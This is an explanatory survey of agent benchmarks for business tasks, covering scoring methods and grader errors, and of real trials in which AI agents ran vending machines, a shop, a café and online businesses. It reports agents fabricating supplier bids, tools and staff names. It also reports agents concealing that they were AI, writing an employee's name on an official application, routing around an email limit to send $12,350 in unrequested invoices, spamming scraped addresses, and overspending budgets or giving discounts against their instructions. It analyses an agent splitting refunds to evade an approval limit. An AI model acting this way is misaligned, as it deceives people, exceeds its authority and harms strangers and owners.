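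*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checks the escalation itself. In one task, a customer named Dana has an urgent billing problem that the company's help pages don't solve. The agent has to identify her, classify the problem and search the help pages before it opens a case for another team. It must then tell her the real case number, its status and which team has it. The agent fails if it promises a credit that the rules don't support, or if it escalates without telling her. The benchmark also checks the order of the agent's actions, so an agent can't pass by escalating first and looking for an answer later, which a check of the end state alone would miss.

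### How far benchmarks cover approval chains

ThinkingBox, built at Microsoft, comes closer to testing approvals inside a company. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, an online bank's IT support and a consulting firm's staff support. In one type of task, a bank employee asks for access to an internal application. The agent has to check her role, current access and required approvals, then grant the request or escalate it.

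The scoring program checks the access, approval and ticket records, and checks that nobody gained unauthorised privileges. An agent therefore fails if it grants access without the required approval. It also fails if it escalates when it should have granted access, because the employee's records won't show the access she was due. The scoring penalises both errors from the refund example equally.

Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of all tasks on a single try, but only 47.5% in all of 20 tries. The second figure matters more for rules about access, because one wrongly granted permission can be enough to leak data. Neither figure shows how often agents exceeded their authority, because both combine all types of task and error. Some failures are merely clerical. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that a correct decision fails if the agent records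 it with nonstandard values.

A real approval chain has several parts that these tasks leave out. A company may set a spending limit for each employee and let a deputy approve purchases while the manager is away. It may also require *separation of duties*, so that the person who orders goods can't approve the payment. In ThinkingBox and tau-bench, the agent talks only to the person making the request. In AutomationBench, the agent gets a single instruction and can't wait for anyone to answer a question. So none of the three tests how an agent behaves while a manager's decision is pending, or after the manager says no.

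An agent has the most reason to exceed its authority at those moments. Suppose the kettle shop's agent may refund up to $50, a customer demands $90, and the owner is away for two days. The agent could pay two refunds of $45, each within its limit. An end-state check applied to each payment separately would pass both.

Long business simulations would be a natural place to test this because they already track time and have consequences for delay. Business Arena makes agents wait for permission, but from a market regulator rather than a manager. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents can write to management but only get an automatic reply. A designer could replace that reply with a manager who sometimes responds slowly, refuses or asks for more information. The simulation could then record how often the agent paid without permission, how often it asked needlessly, and how much business it lost while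 waiting.

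## Scoring an agent over many steps

A run with a simulated manager who answered slowly or said no would produce a long record of payments, questions and delays. Researchers would then have to score that record, and different scoring methods can give very different results for the same run.

### Five ways to score one refund

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop asks for a $60 refund. The agent should look up her order, get the owner's approval, pay the refund and tell her, but it does everything except ask the owner. In the table, a *rubric* is a list of criteria that a grader applies.

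| Method | Result for this run | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | The balance falls by $60, as it would after an approved refund | How the agent made or spent the money |
| End-state check | Pass, unless the correct end state includes an approval record | Anything that leaves no trace in the database |
| Partial credit | Three of four steps, or 75% | How serious the missing step is |
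| Rubric graded by a language model | Probably a fail, if the rubric mentions approval | False statements that the grader believes, such as a claim that the owner agreed |
| Process measure | One unauthorised payment | Whether the customer got what she needed |

A final score shows whether the shop made money, but not how the agent behaved. For example, according to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in Vending-Bench, where it averaged $11,182.

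Process measures can help locate the steps that matter. *SABER* (2025) separates lookups in tau-bench from actions that change records, such as issuing a refund. On the retail tasks, each additional deviation in the number of record-changing actions lowered the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. One such deviation would cut an 80% chance of success to between 14% and 34%. This effect is partly built into the benchmark, because a wrong change usually fails tau-bench's end-state check. The wrong change may itself result from an earlier careless search.

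Researchers can also check each change against the rules when the agent makes it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares this kind of check with other graders and with human labels on τ²-bench. This successor to tau-bench has separate tools for reading and writing. In the kettle shop, the check would show that the agent had no approval at the time of payment, even if it got one an hour later.

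### Partial credit

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, designed an early formula for partial credit. Their benchmark has 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has several checkpoints worth a set number of points, such as contacting the right finance director. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

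An agent scores 37.5% if it earns three of four points and 100% if it earns all four. The second half of the formula keeps agents from getting high scores by starting many tasks and finishing none.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the available points overall and about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were not near misses. These results are old now.

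A nearly complete task can also be of little use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on a benchmark of legal work, but met all of them on only 16.9% of the 1,235 tasks. If the model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have passed fewer than 1% of tasks with 56 criteria, the median number, and only 15% of the shortest tasks, which have 23. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. As with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on AutomationBench, which figure matters more depends on whether a person checks the work.

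Checkpoints can unfairly penalize an agent that takes an unexpected but valid route. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints, reduces this problem by comparing the final state with all of them, in no fixed order. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) goes further on some tasks. If the final file is correct, the agent gets credit for earlier checkpoints, such as reading the inputs, even when the record contains no evidence of them. This is reasonable for reading, since the agent could hardly have produced the file otherwise, but it would be a mistake for approvals, because an agent can produce a correct payment file without getting approval.

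### Success on every attempt

An owner who lets an agent handle the same kind of request every day needs to know whether it succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this with tau-bench. They call it *pass^k*, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials, and in 15 of them all four are successes. The estimate is 15/70, or about 21%, although a single attempt succeeds 75% of the time. Researchers calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks.

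The counting formula is unbiased, whereas raising 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%, produces estimates that are too high on average. With only eight trials, the observed success rate may be too high or too low by luck, and taking the fourth power inflates the high results more than it deflates the low ones.

The similar-looking *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the example, pass@4 is 100%, because only two trials failed, so any four must include a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.2% of the time on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

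The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Anthropic ran several Claude models three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office work, online commerce and research:

| Model | Average of single attempts | Success in at least one of three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9% | 67.6% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Opus 4.8 led on the first two measures, but Opus 4.7 was more consistent. The models differ by five tasks in the last column, so the order could easily change in a repeat. Both models solved about half of the tasks every time and failed about a third every time. Some of those failures don't reflect the models' abilities, since Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published.

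Running each task once can't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which measures how agents work before the end of a task, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks in the latest version of tau-bench, but runs each task only once per setup. It notes that its error estimates therefore don't include this variation.

### Errors in the graders

All these measures depend on the grader being right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for testing this and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist mainly covers whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the skill in question, and whether a passing grade means that it completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first, and seven with the second.

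On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent is easy to run, and readers can use its score to judge how much of any other agent's score might come from inaction.

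*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) proposes a fix for scoring impossible tasks. An agent gets full credit only if it gives the correct reason for refusing, after it has seen the decisive evidence and before it makes any forbidden change. One weakness is that the same language model, GPT-5.5, acts as the agent and judges the reason, so both may misinterpret the rule in the same way.

Graders also fail correct work. In a task from τ²-bench, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the grader rejected this because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. The agent had made every change to the database correctly.

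The 24 faulty airline tasks that Princeton HAL identified contain many such errors. According to its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys have the wrong passenger details or cancel flights that can't be cancelled under the policy, and some tasks include requests for changes to dates that have already passed. An agent that follows the policy will fail any task whose answer key violates it.

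An audit of a benchmark's grading can easily miss either wrongful failures or wrongful passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks, including one built on ServiceNow's business software, had marked as failures. Checking only failed runs can uncover correct work that the graders rejected, but not bad work that they passed. Re-running the reference solution can also miss errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that the reference answer and the re-run share, which make them agree on a wrong result.

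The largest error in these audits came from the connection between tau-bench and a separate harness. Tau-bench works out the correct end state by running the reference solution in the same database that the agent used, and it never restores the agent's version. Its own program reads the score before this can cause an error. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a harness that scored each conversation again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. The recorded success rate over 4,320 conversations was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions in a clean database. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first. Chen attributes the false scores to this harness and does not claim that the official ones are too high.

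Gao and Zhou, whose audit Chen cites, measured an error rate for ordinary runs. They checked 300 completed runs on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, the version after τ²-bench, and found that the score disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 of them (8%). An error rate of that size wouldn't matter much when comparing agents that score 40% and 80%, but it matters more at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are often only a few points apart.

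Sierra, the company that created tau-bench, has since repaired many tasks. It credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and corrections from Anthropic and others. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared the files and found substantial changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks between June 2025 and March 2026, so scores from before and after these changes are not comparable. The policy documents did not change, even though ambiguous rules had caused problems in seven of the 29 tasks. The repaired tasks avoid the ambiguity, but an agent that applies the same policy to a new situation may still face it.

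### Language models as judges

A program can check a bank balance but not whether an apology was appropriate, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In some settings, these judges agree closely with people. *AgencyBench* (2026) had four experts score 50 tasks using the same rubrics as its judge. Agreement was 0.93 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

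Judges seem to do worse when they have to guess how a person felt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in tau-bench's 165 tasks and then rate the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales of three to five options, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed, and 0.83 points higher on how willing the customer would be to use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

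OSWorld 2.0 limits the effect of judges' errors on its scores. Its judges answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving general ratings, and its designers test each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. Judges determine only 11.5% of the total score.

Zhou and colleagues also compared people's verdicts with tau-bench's end-state check. Customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore slightly more likely to consider a conversation successful if it had failed the check. The check passed 63.6% of the human conversations, so the two verdicts agreed only about 53% of the time.

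The customers aren't necessarily right, though. A customer who gets a refund against the rules will probably call the conversation a success, but the shop's owner won't. Some tasks also had faulty answer keys. An owner needs both the end-state check and the customer's rating because they measure different things.

### Simulated users

The choice of simulated customer can change an agent's score as much as replacing the agent's own model would. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

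Most simulated customers make the agent's job too easy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at once, so the agent had less to draw out of them. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, telling the simulator to behave more like a person made some features more realistic but moved the agent's success rates further from those with people.

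An average can hide these errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks GPT-4o never solved with simulated customers to tasks it always solved, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. But on the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and 0% in simulation, while on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear with any new group of customers, because those tasks were chosen for failing in all five trial runs, and some had probably failed by bad luck.

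The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. Tests with simulated customers predicted the results less accurately for AAVE speakers, so a company that tested only in simulation would probably not notice the problem.

A simulated customer can also break the rules of the test by revealing a fact too early, inventing one or ending the conversation too soon. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well simulated customers follow these rules, separately from the agent's score. It doesn't measure whether they behave like people, so a simulated customer could score well and still be too polite.

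Inflated scores wouldn't affect the ranking of agents if every agent's score were inflated equally. Neither study's results show whether this is the case, because both compared customers while keeping the agent fixed. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a small sample of easy and hard tasks with several agents to check whether the ranking holds.

### Can five runs rank two models?

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists a balance of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs each, but doesn't define the ±. It could be the *standard deviation*, which describes how much single runs differ, or the *standard error*, which describes how uncertain the average is. With five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, so single runs vary more than twice as much if the ± is a standard error than if it is a standard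 deviation. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a page about another Andon Labs benchmark, gives a standard error for its scores, which suggests that Vending-Bench 2 might do the same but doesn't confirm it.

Fortunately, we can do the calculation both ways. The gap between the two averages is $245, and its standard error is

√(standard error of Opus 5² + standard error of Opus 4.7²)

If the published figures are standard deviations, the two standard errors are $936 and $528, and the formula gives $1,075.

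| | If ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | $1,075 | $2,404 |
| 95% range for the true gap | Opus 5 between $2,400 behind and $2,800 ahead | Opus 5 between $5,600 behind and $6,100 ahead |
| Runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $245 | About 750 | About 3,800 |

Five runs are too few to rank these two models on either reading. Running a model 750 times would cost $78,000 even at GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run. It would make more sense to call the result a tie.

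The definition of the ± does matter for larger gaps, such as GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred if the ± is a standard deviation, but more than one time in ten if it is a standard error. The leaderboard doesn't specify which it is, though adding one word would be enough.

These calculations assume results follow a bell curve, but a business simulation may produce a few very bad runs. The leaderboard lets readers switch from the ordinary average to the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root, so one very low balance counts for more. Suppose one agent ends all five runs with $9,000, while another ends four with $12,000 and one with $1,000. The second agent has the higher average, $9,800, but its geometric mean is only about $7,300, compared with $9,000 for the first. An owner with a single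 shop might reasonably prefer the first agent.

### The effect of the harness

More runs don't help if the harness lowers one model's score. In May 2026, Andon Labs was surprised that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than older Claude models on Vending-Bench 2, so it reran Opus 4.8 with reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max". The model did much better at the lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

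Andon Labs suspects that the harness is responsible. An agent's reasoning takes up space in its history, and when the history gets too long, the harness condenses it and loses details. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, and the harness condensed its history more than twice as often. The agent may therefore have lost more of its record of prices and promises.

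The experiment shows that the effort setting affects results, but it doesn't show that lost memory is the reason. Longer reasoning could itself lead to worse decisions. To find out, researchers could keep the effort at Max and give the agent more room for its history. Claude Fable 5 also got its best result at high effort, $5,680 according to Anthropic. Vending-Bench uses its own system for managing history, so Anthropic left Claude's built-in one off during its tests. A company that used the built-in system might get different results from the same model.

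### Combining profit and conduct

Suppose three agents each run the kettle shop for a year. One way to compare them is a *weighted sum*, which subtracts a fixed penalty from an agent's profit for each unauthorised refund. The table uses penalties of $150, the cost given earlier, and $500.

| Agent | Profit | Unauthorised refunds | Score with a $150 penalty | Score with a $500 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
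| A | $10,000 | 4 | $9,400 | $8,000 |
| B | $8,500 | 0 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| C | $8,000 | 2 | $7,700 | $7,000 |

Agent A ranks first with the low penalty and Agent B with the high one, and the order reverses at $375. A weighted sum gives a clear ranking, but that ranking depends on the penalty chosen. Weights that look neutral also affect the ranking. Zhou and colleagues rate simulated customers by an equally weighted average of six measures, on which DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. But GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.1 on the measure of how closely an agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to report the separate measures as well as the average.

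A *hard constraint* disqualifies any agent that exceeds a limit, whatever its profit. If the shop allows at most one unauthorised refund a year, only B qualifies. The independent version of AutomationBench does this by giving zero to an agent that breaks a guardrail. A hard constraint suits conduct that an owner would never accept, such as fraud. But it needs a lot of data, because rare violations may not show up in a short test. An agent that makes no unauthorised refund in 100 opportunities could still make one in almost 3% of opportunities over the long run.

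The third option is to publish *separate measures* and leave the choice to the reader. The reader can rule out agent C, which earns less than B and breaks the rules more often. A and B both remain, because each is better than the other on one measure. Economists call such a set of options a *Pareto frontier*. To choose between the two, the owner only has to decide whether avoiding an unauthorised refund is worth more than $375 to her. Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* plots a Pareto frontier for accuracy and cost, with bars that show each agent's best and worst runs. With many measures, few agents would be worse than another on all of them, so a long list of scores may not narrow the choice much.

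## From simulation to real businesses: Project Vend, Andon Market and Make Me a Million-Bench

In a simulated shop, the customers are invented and nobody loses real money. Since 2025, Andon Labs and a few others have let agents run real vending machines, shops and online businesses. These trials are too few and too varied to give reliable averages, but they show which failures seen in simulations also happen in real businesses, and which problems the simulations leave out.

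### Project Vend

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The agent, Claudius, sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes, according to the news site Observer. It lost money at first. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and Anthropic employees talked it into steep discounts.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the company had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms by August 2025. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and customers could ask them for special orders on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the machines and helped with purchases for a fee. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the staff stepped in regularly.

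The worst losses came from conversations with customers. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 to spend and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, though much of it was probably never realized, because the agent later cancelled the Happy Hour orders. It did so only after someone asked whether the offer made financial sense, which prompted it to ask Andon Labs for guidance.

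Andon Labs blames the agents' mistakes on the models' training as helpful chatbots. The agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it, and one created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped. Anthropic similarly concluded that the models made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

The agents also made things up to satisfy customers. One based on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, then supplied its name and technical details when a staff member challenged it. Another, based on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and listed four names, even though it had just reasoned that it should not fabricate real names.

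Anthropic and Andon Labs later updated the system and gave Claudius two AI colleagues, a merchandise designer called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Claudius became better at finding products, pricing them above cost and completing sales. The business became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, according to Observer, which gives no amounts. Because several things changed, we can't tell how much Seymour Cash contributed. The *Safety Report* describes an AI chief executive that caused trouble at one deployment. When staff took more than half an hour to deal with refunds, it wrote repeatedly in its notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis.

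Anthropic says that the improved system handled good-faith customers better. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal tested Claudius with journalists who tried to break it. According to AdExchanger's *Anthropic's Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won't Take Its Medicine*, the newspaper's machine bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave away goods in an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All" and spent more than twice its budget. Anthropic considered this a useful stress test. Neither these journalists nor the employees of AI companies are typical customers. Andon Labs reports several attempts to trick its agents every day at every site, so an ordinary office might have given better results.

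### Andon Market

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, leasing a store in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a corporate card to an agent named Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the lease, so the shop has to earn money to last. Luna chose to sell books, candles, games and snacks. It hired painters and other contractors, interviewed applicants and took on two full-time workers. The shop, called Andon Market, opened in April.

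The shop has lost money from the start. Bloomberg put the early losses at about $13,000, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Observer cites Luna's estimate of $6,000 to $8,000 in monthly revenue, or $200 to $270 a day, against $14,300 in monthly costs.

After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report. Luna's estimate implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. But if the shop lost $49,000 in the roughly four months after Bloomberg's figure, it was losing about $12,000 a month. Luna may have left out some costs, or sales may have dropped once the opening publicity faded. At $12,000 a month, the remaining $38,000 would have lasted about three more months.

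Luna was a very lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Luna told workers not to worry each of the 27 times they arrived late. It also offered one worker an advance through the payment app Venmo, though it had no Venmo account, and posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. On another day, nobody came to work because of Luna's mistake in the schedule, according to Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara*. But one of Andon Labs' agents did dismiss a worker, which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in August as the first time an AI had done so.

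People made up for many of these errors. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they can't lose wages because of a bad decision by Luna. Its staff pointed out mistakes in the shop's logo and discussed weekend staffing with Luna, which then changed its plan. One worker told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Without this help, Luna would probably have lost more than the $62,000 it did.

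Luna was also selective about telling job applicants that it was an AI. It told Andon Labs that saying so at the start would confuse candidates and put off good ones. But when an applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Accounts of its first weeks are more positive than later ones. Observer reports sales of 10,000 Swedish kronor (about $1,070) in the first week, while PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) for the first two. If both figures are right, second-week sales were more than three times those of the first. Two unusual deals, together worth more than a quarter of the two-week total, may explain part of the increase. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away,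 and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

These early figures are revenue, not profit. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Petersson said the café had lost 6,000 over a few months, but he didn't name the currency. His chart excludes fixed costs, which normally include rent, so the full loss was presumably larger.

Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to place costly emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would have exploded.

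Other problems arose because Mona had no legal identity. Many Swedish companies ask for BankID, a digital ID that only a person can have. According to Vedomosti, Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would give priority to a human.

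Mona first ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed to give one customer a 99% discount. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate but perhaps too strict. It refused to give anything to an influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café to them. Petersson thought the promotion might have been a good investment.

After about a month, the café seemed to be doing better with GPT-5.5. But Gemini had run it during the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual customers and requests, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is the better manager. The result so far matches E-Commerce Bench, which ranked GPT-5.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Business Arena ranked them in the opposite order, so the café would have matched one of the two benchmarks whichever model did better.

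### Fifteen businesses in three days

In Andon Market and the café, Andon Labs chose the type of business or at least its location. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published by early December 2026, leaves the whole choice to the agents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each started five online businesses and tried to make as much profit as possible, but all fifteen businesses lost money. Their ideas included printing funeral programmes at short notice and a business called Santa Picked Up.

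| Developer of the model | Results of the five businesses | Average loss | Businesses with a sale | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | $89 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | $203 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | $256 | 1 | 1 |

The averages are calculated from Andon Labs' list of results. The other details are less certain. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, says that each business had $1,000 and that the trial lasted 77 hours. It names two of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not Google's. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models, so Google's result may not belong to Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Vending-Bench 2 in November. SnipVote's averages match Andon Labs' list, but its page says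 that only Claude earned revenue, while Andon Labs records a sale for one of Google's businesses.

OpenAI's model lost the least money because it did so little. According to SnipVote, it avoided advertising and made no sales. A business that spent nothing would have kept its full $1,000 and beaten all fifteen, much as an agent that returned only empty responses beat GPT-4o on tau-bench's airline tasks. SnipVote reports that Claude's businesses took in $698, which would mean they spent about $1,700 to get it. That was a poor return, but an owner might still learn more from eleven sales than from none.

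Three days is also too short to judge most businesses. A sensible founder might spend more than she earns for months while she finds out what customers want. The ranking by loss would place her below a founder who never started.

With five businesses per model, the gap between Google's model and OpenAI's is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, results this clearly separated would occur less than one time in fifty. The gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's is much less certain because it comes largely from the funeral business. Without that business, Claude's average loss would be $128.

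### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs ran a similar trial with more models and less money, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each of the seven agents got $300, its own computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments. The agents had 72 hours, and their only instruction was to make as much money as they could, starting immediately.

None of the agents earned anything, except for $5 that one paid itself. They spent $360 of their $2,100, and the model fees came to about $2,800. In total, they attracted 11 genuine visitors. Most of the agents chose to pause and do nothing for most of the time. Muse, a model from Meta, paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

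Two of the agents that did work behaved badly. Qwen 3.8 started a service that checks software for problems, and it emailed free reports to programmers. When its email providers limited how much it could send, it found that the payment company Stripe would email invoices on its behalf. It then billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive and concluded that they were a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them offers to rewrite their résumés, in some cases three times a day. It also sent $81 of unrequested invoices after reaching its own email limit.

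When Bottleneck Labs learned what both agents were doing, it stopped them and cancelled the invoices, but the strangers had already received the emails. This is the kind of harm Pan and colleagues had in mind when they advised against using a live business as a first test.

GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' websites and got no reply. In an earlier 24-hour trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it took over an existing phone app and raised its users from 61 to 66, but earned no new revenue and lost $447. Its cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably model fees.

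The same model earned more than any other on E-Commerce Bench and came second on Business Arena and CEO-Bench. Its failures are consistent with those results because the tasks were so different. In E-Commerce Bench, a formula supplies customers to any store that sells the right products at a reasonable price, whereas nobody had heard of the website repair service.

Five of the fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench made a genuine sale, while none in Bottleneck Labs' trial did. Make Me a Million-Bench used newer models and gave each business more than three times as much money. But with so few businesses, a difference this large in its favor would occur about one time in nine even if every business in both trials had the same chance of a sale.

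### Failures in both settings

Several of the failures in real businesses had appeared in simulations, sometimes a year or more earlier.

| In a real business | In a simulation |
|---|---|
| An AI chief executive treated a short delay in refunds as a catastrophe | Vending-Bench agents treated a late delivery as a crisis |
| Mona repeatedly missed order deadlines and placed needless orders | Agents in RetailBench overlooked products that had run out, and some ordered far too much |
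| Mona wrote to officials in an employee's name | Agents in Vending-Bench 2 told suppliers about offers that did not exist |
| Qwen 3.8 used invoices to get around a limit on emails | DeepSeek V4 Pro kept selling without a permit in Business Arena after a warning |

When the staff of Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it examined past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had never sold anything outside them. But the café had never been open at other times, so its sales couldn't show whether customers would have come. An agent in RetailBench can make the same mistake if it runs out of soup and treats its sales as the full demand. To measure the missing demand, the agent has to stock more soup, and the café has to open early for a few days.

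The simulations were a poor guide to how agents would treat customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, some agents refused refunds to save money, while the agents running real vending machines gave away goods to anyone who argued well. The two settings involved different models and different kinds of customers. In Vending-Bench, a formula determines who buys, so customers can't flatter the agent, invent a discount or correct its arithmetic in their own favour. Reproducing the Happy Hour would require customers who bargain, and some who cheat. Luna's leniency with its staff suggests that newer models still give in to people they talk to regularly. Qwen and Grok, however, were ruthless with people who had never written to them.

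None of the shop simulations covers managing staff or proving one's identity. They also make it too easy to find customers, which was the main obstacle in the two online trials. Another problem in the real shops was that agents made false claims. Luna, for example, told a reporter that it had ordered products that the shop didn't have. AutomationBench comes closest to measuring this, because it records how often an agent wrongly claims to have finished a task.

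### Do benchmark scores predict business results?

A simulated failure that later happens in a real shop is encouraging, but measuring a simulation's predictive validity requires comparing several models' rankings in both settings. The real trials are badly suited to this comparison. Project Vend, the shop and the café have had one agent in charge at a time, with changing models and a lot of human help. Make Me a Million-Bench compared three models, but each chose its own businesses, and two rankings of only three models can easily match by chance.

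With five models, a perfect match would occur by chance only one time in 120. But five copies of Andon Market, each losing $62,000 in four months, would cost $310,000, and there would still be only one shop per model. Luck would have a strong effect on each result, and this weakens the correlation that researchers can observe:

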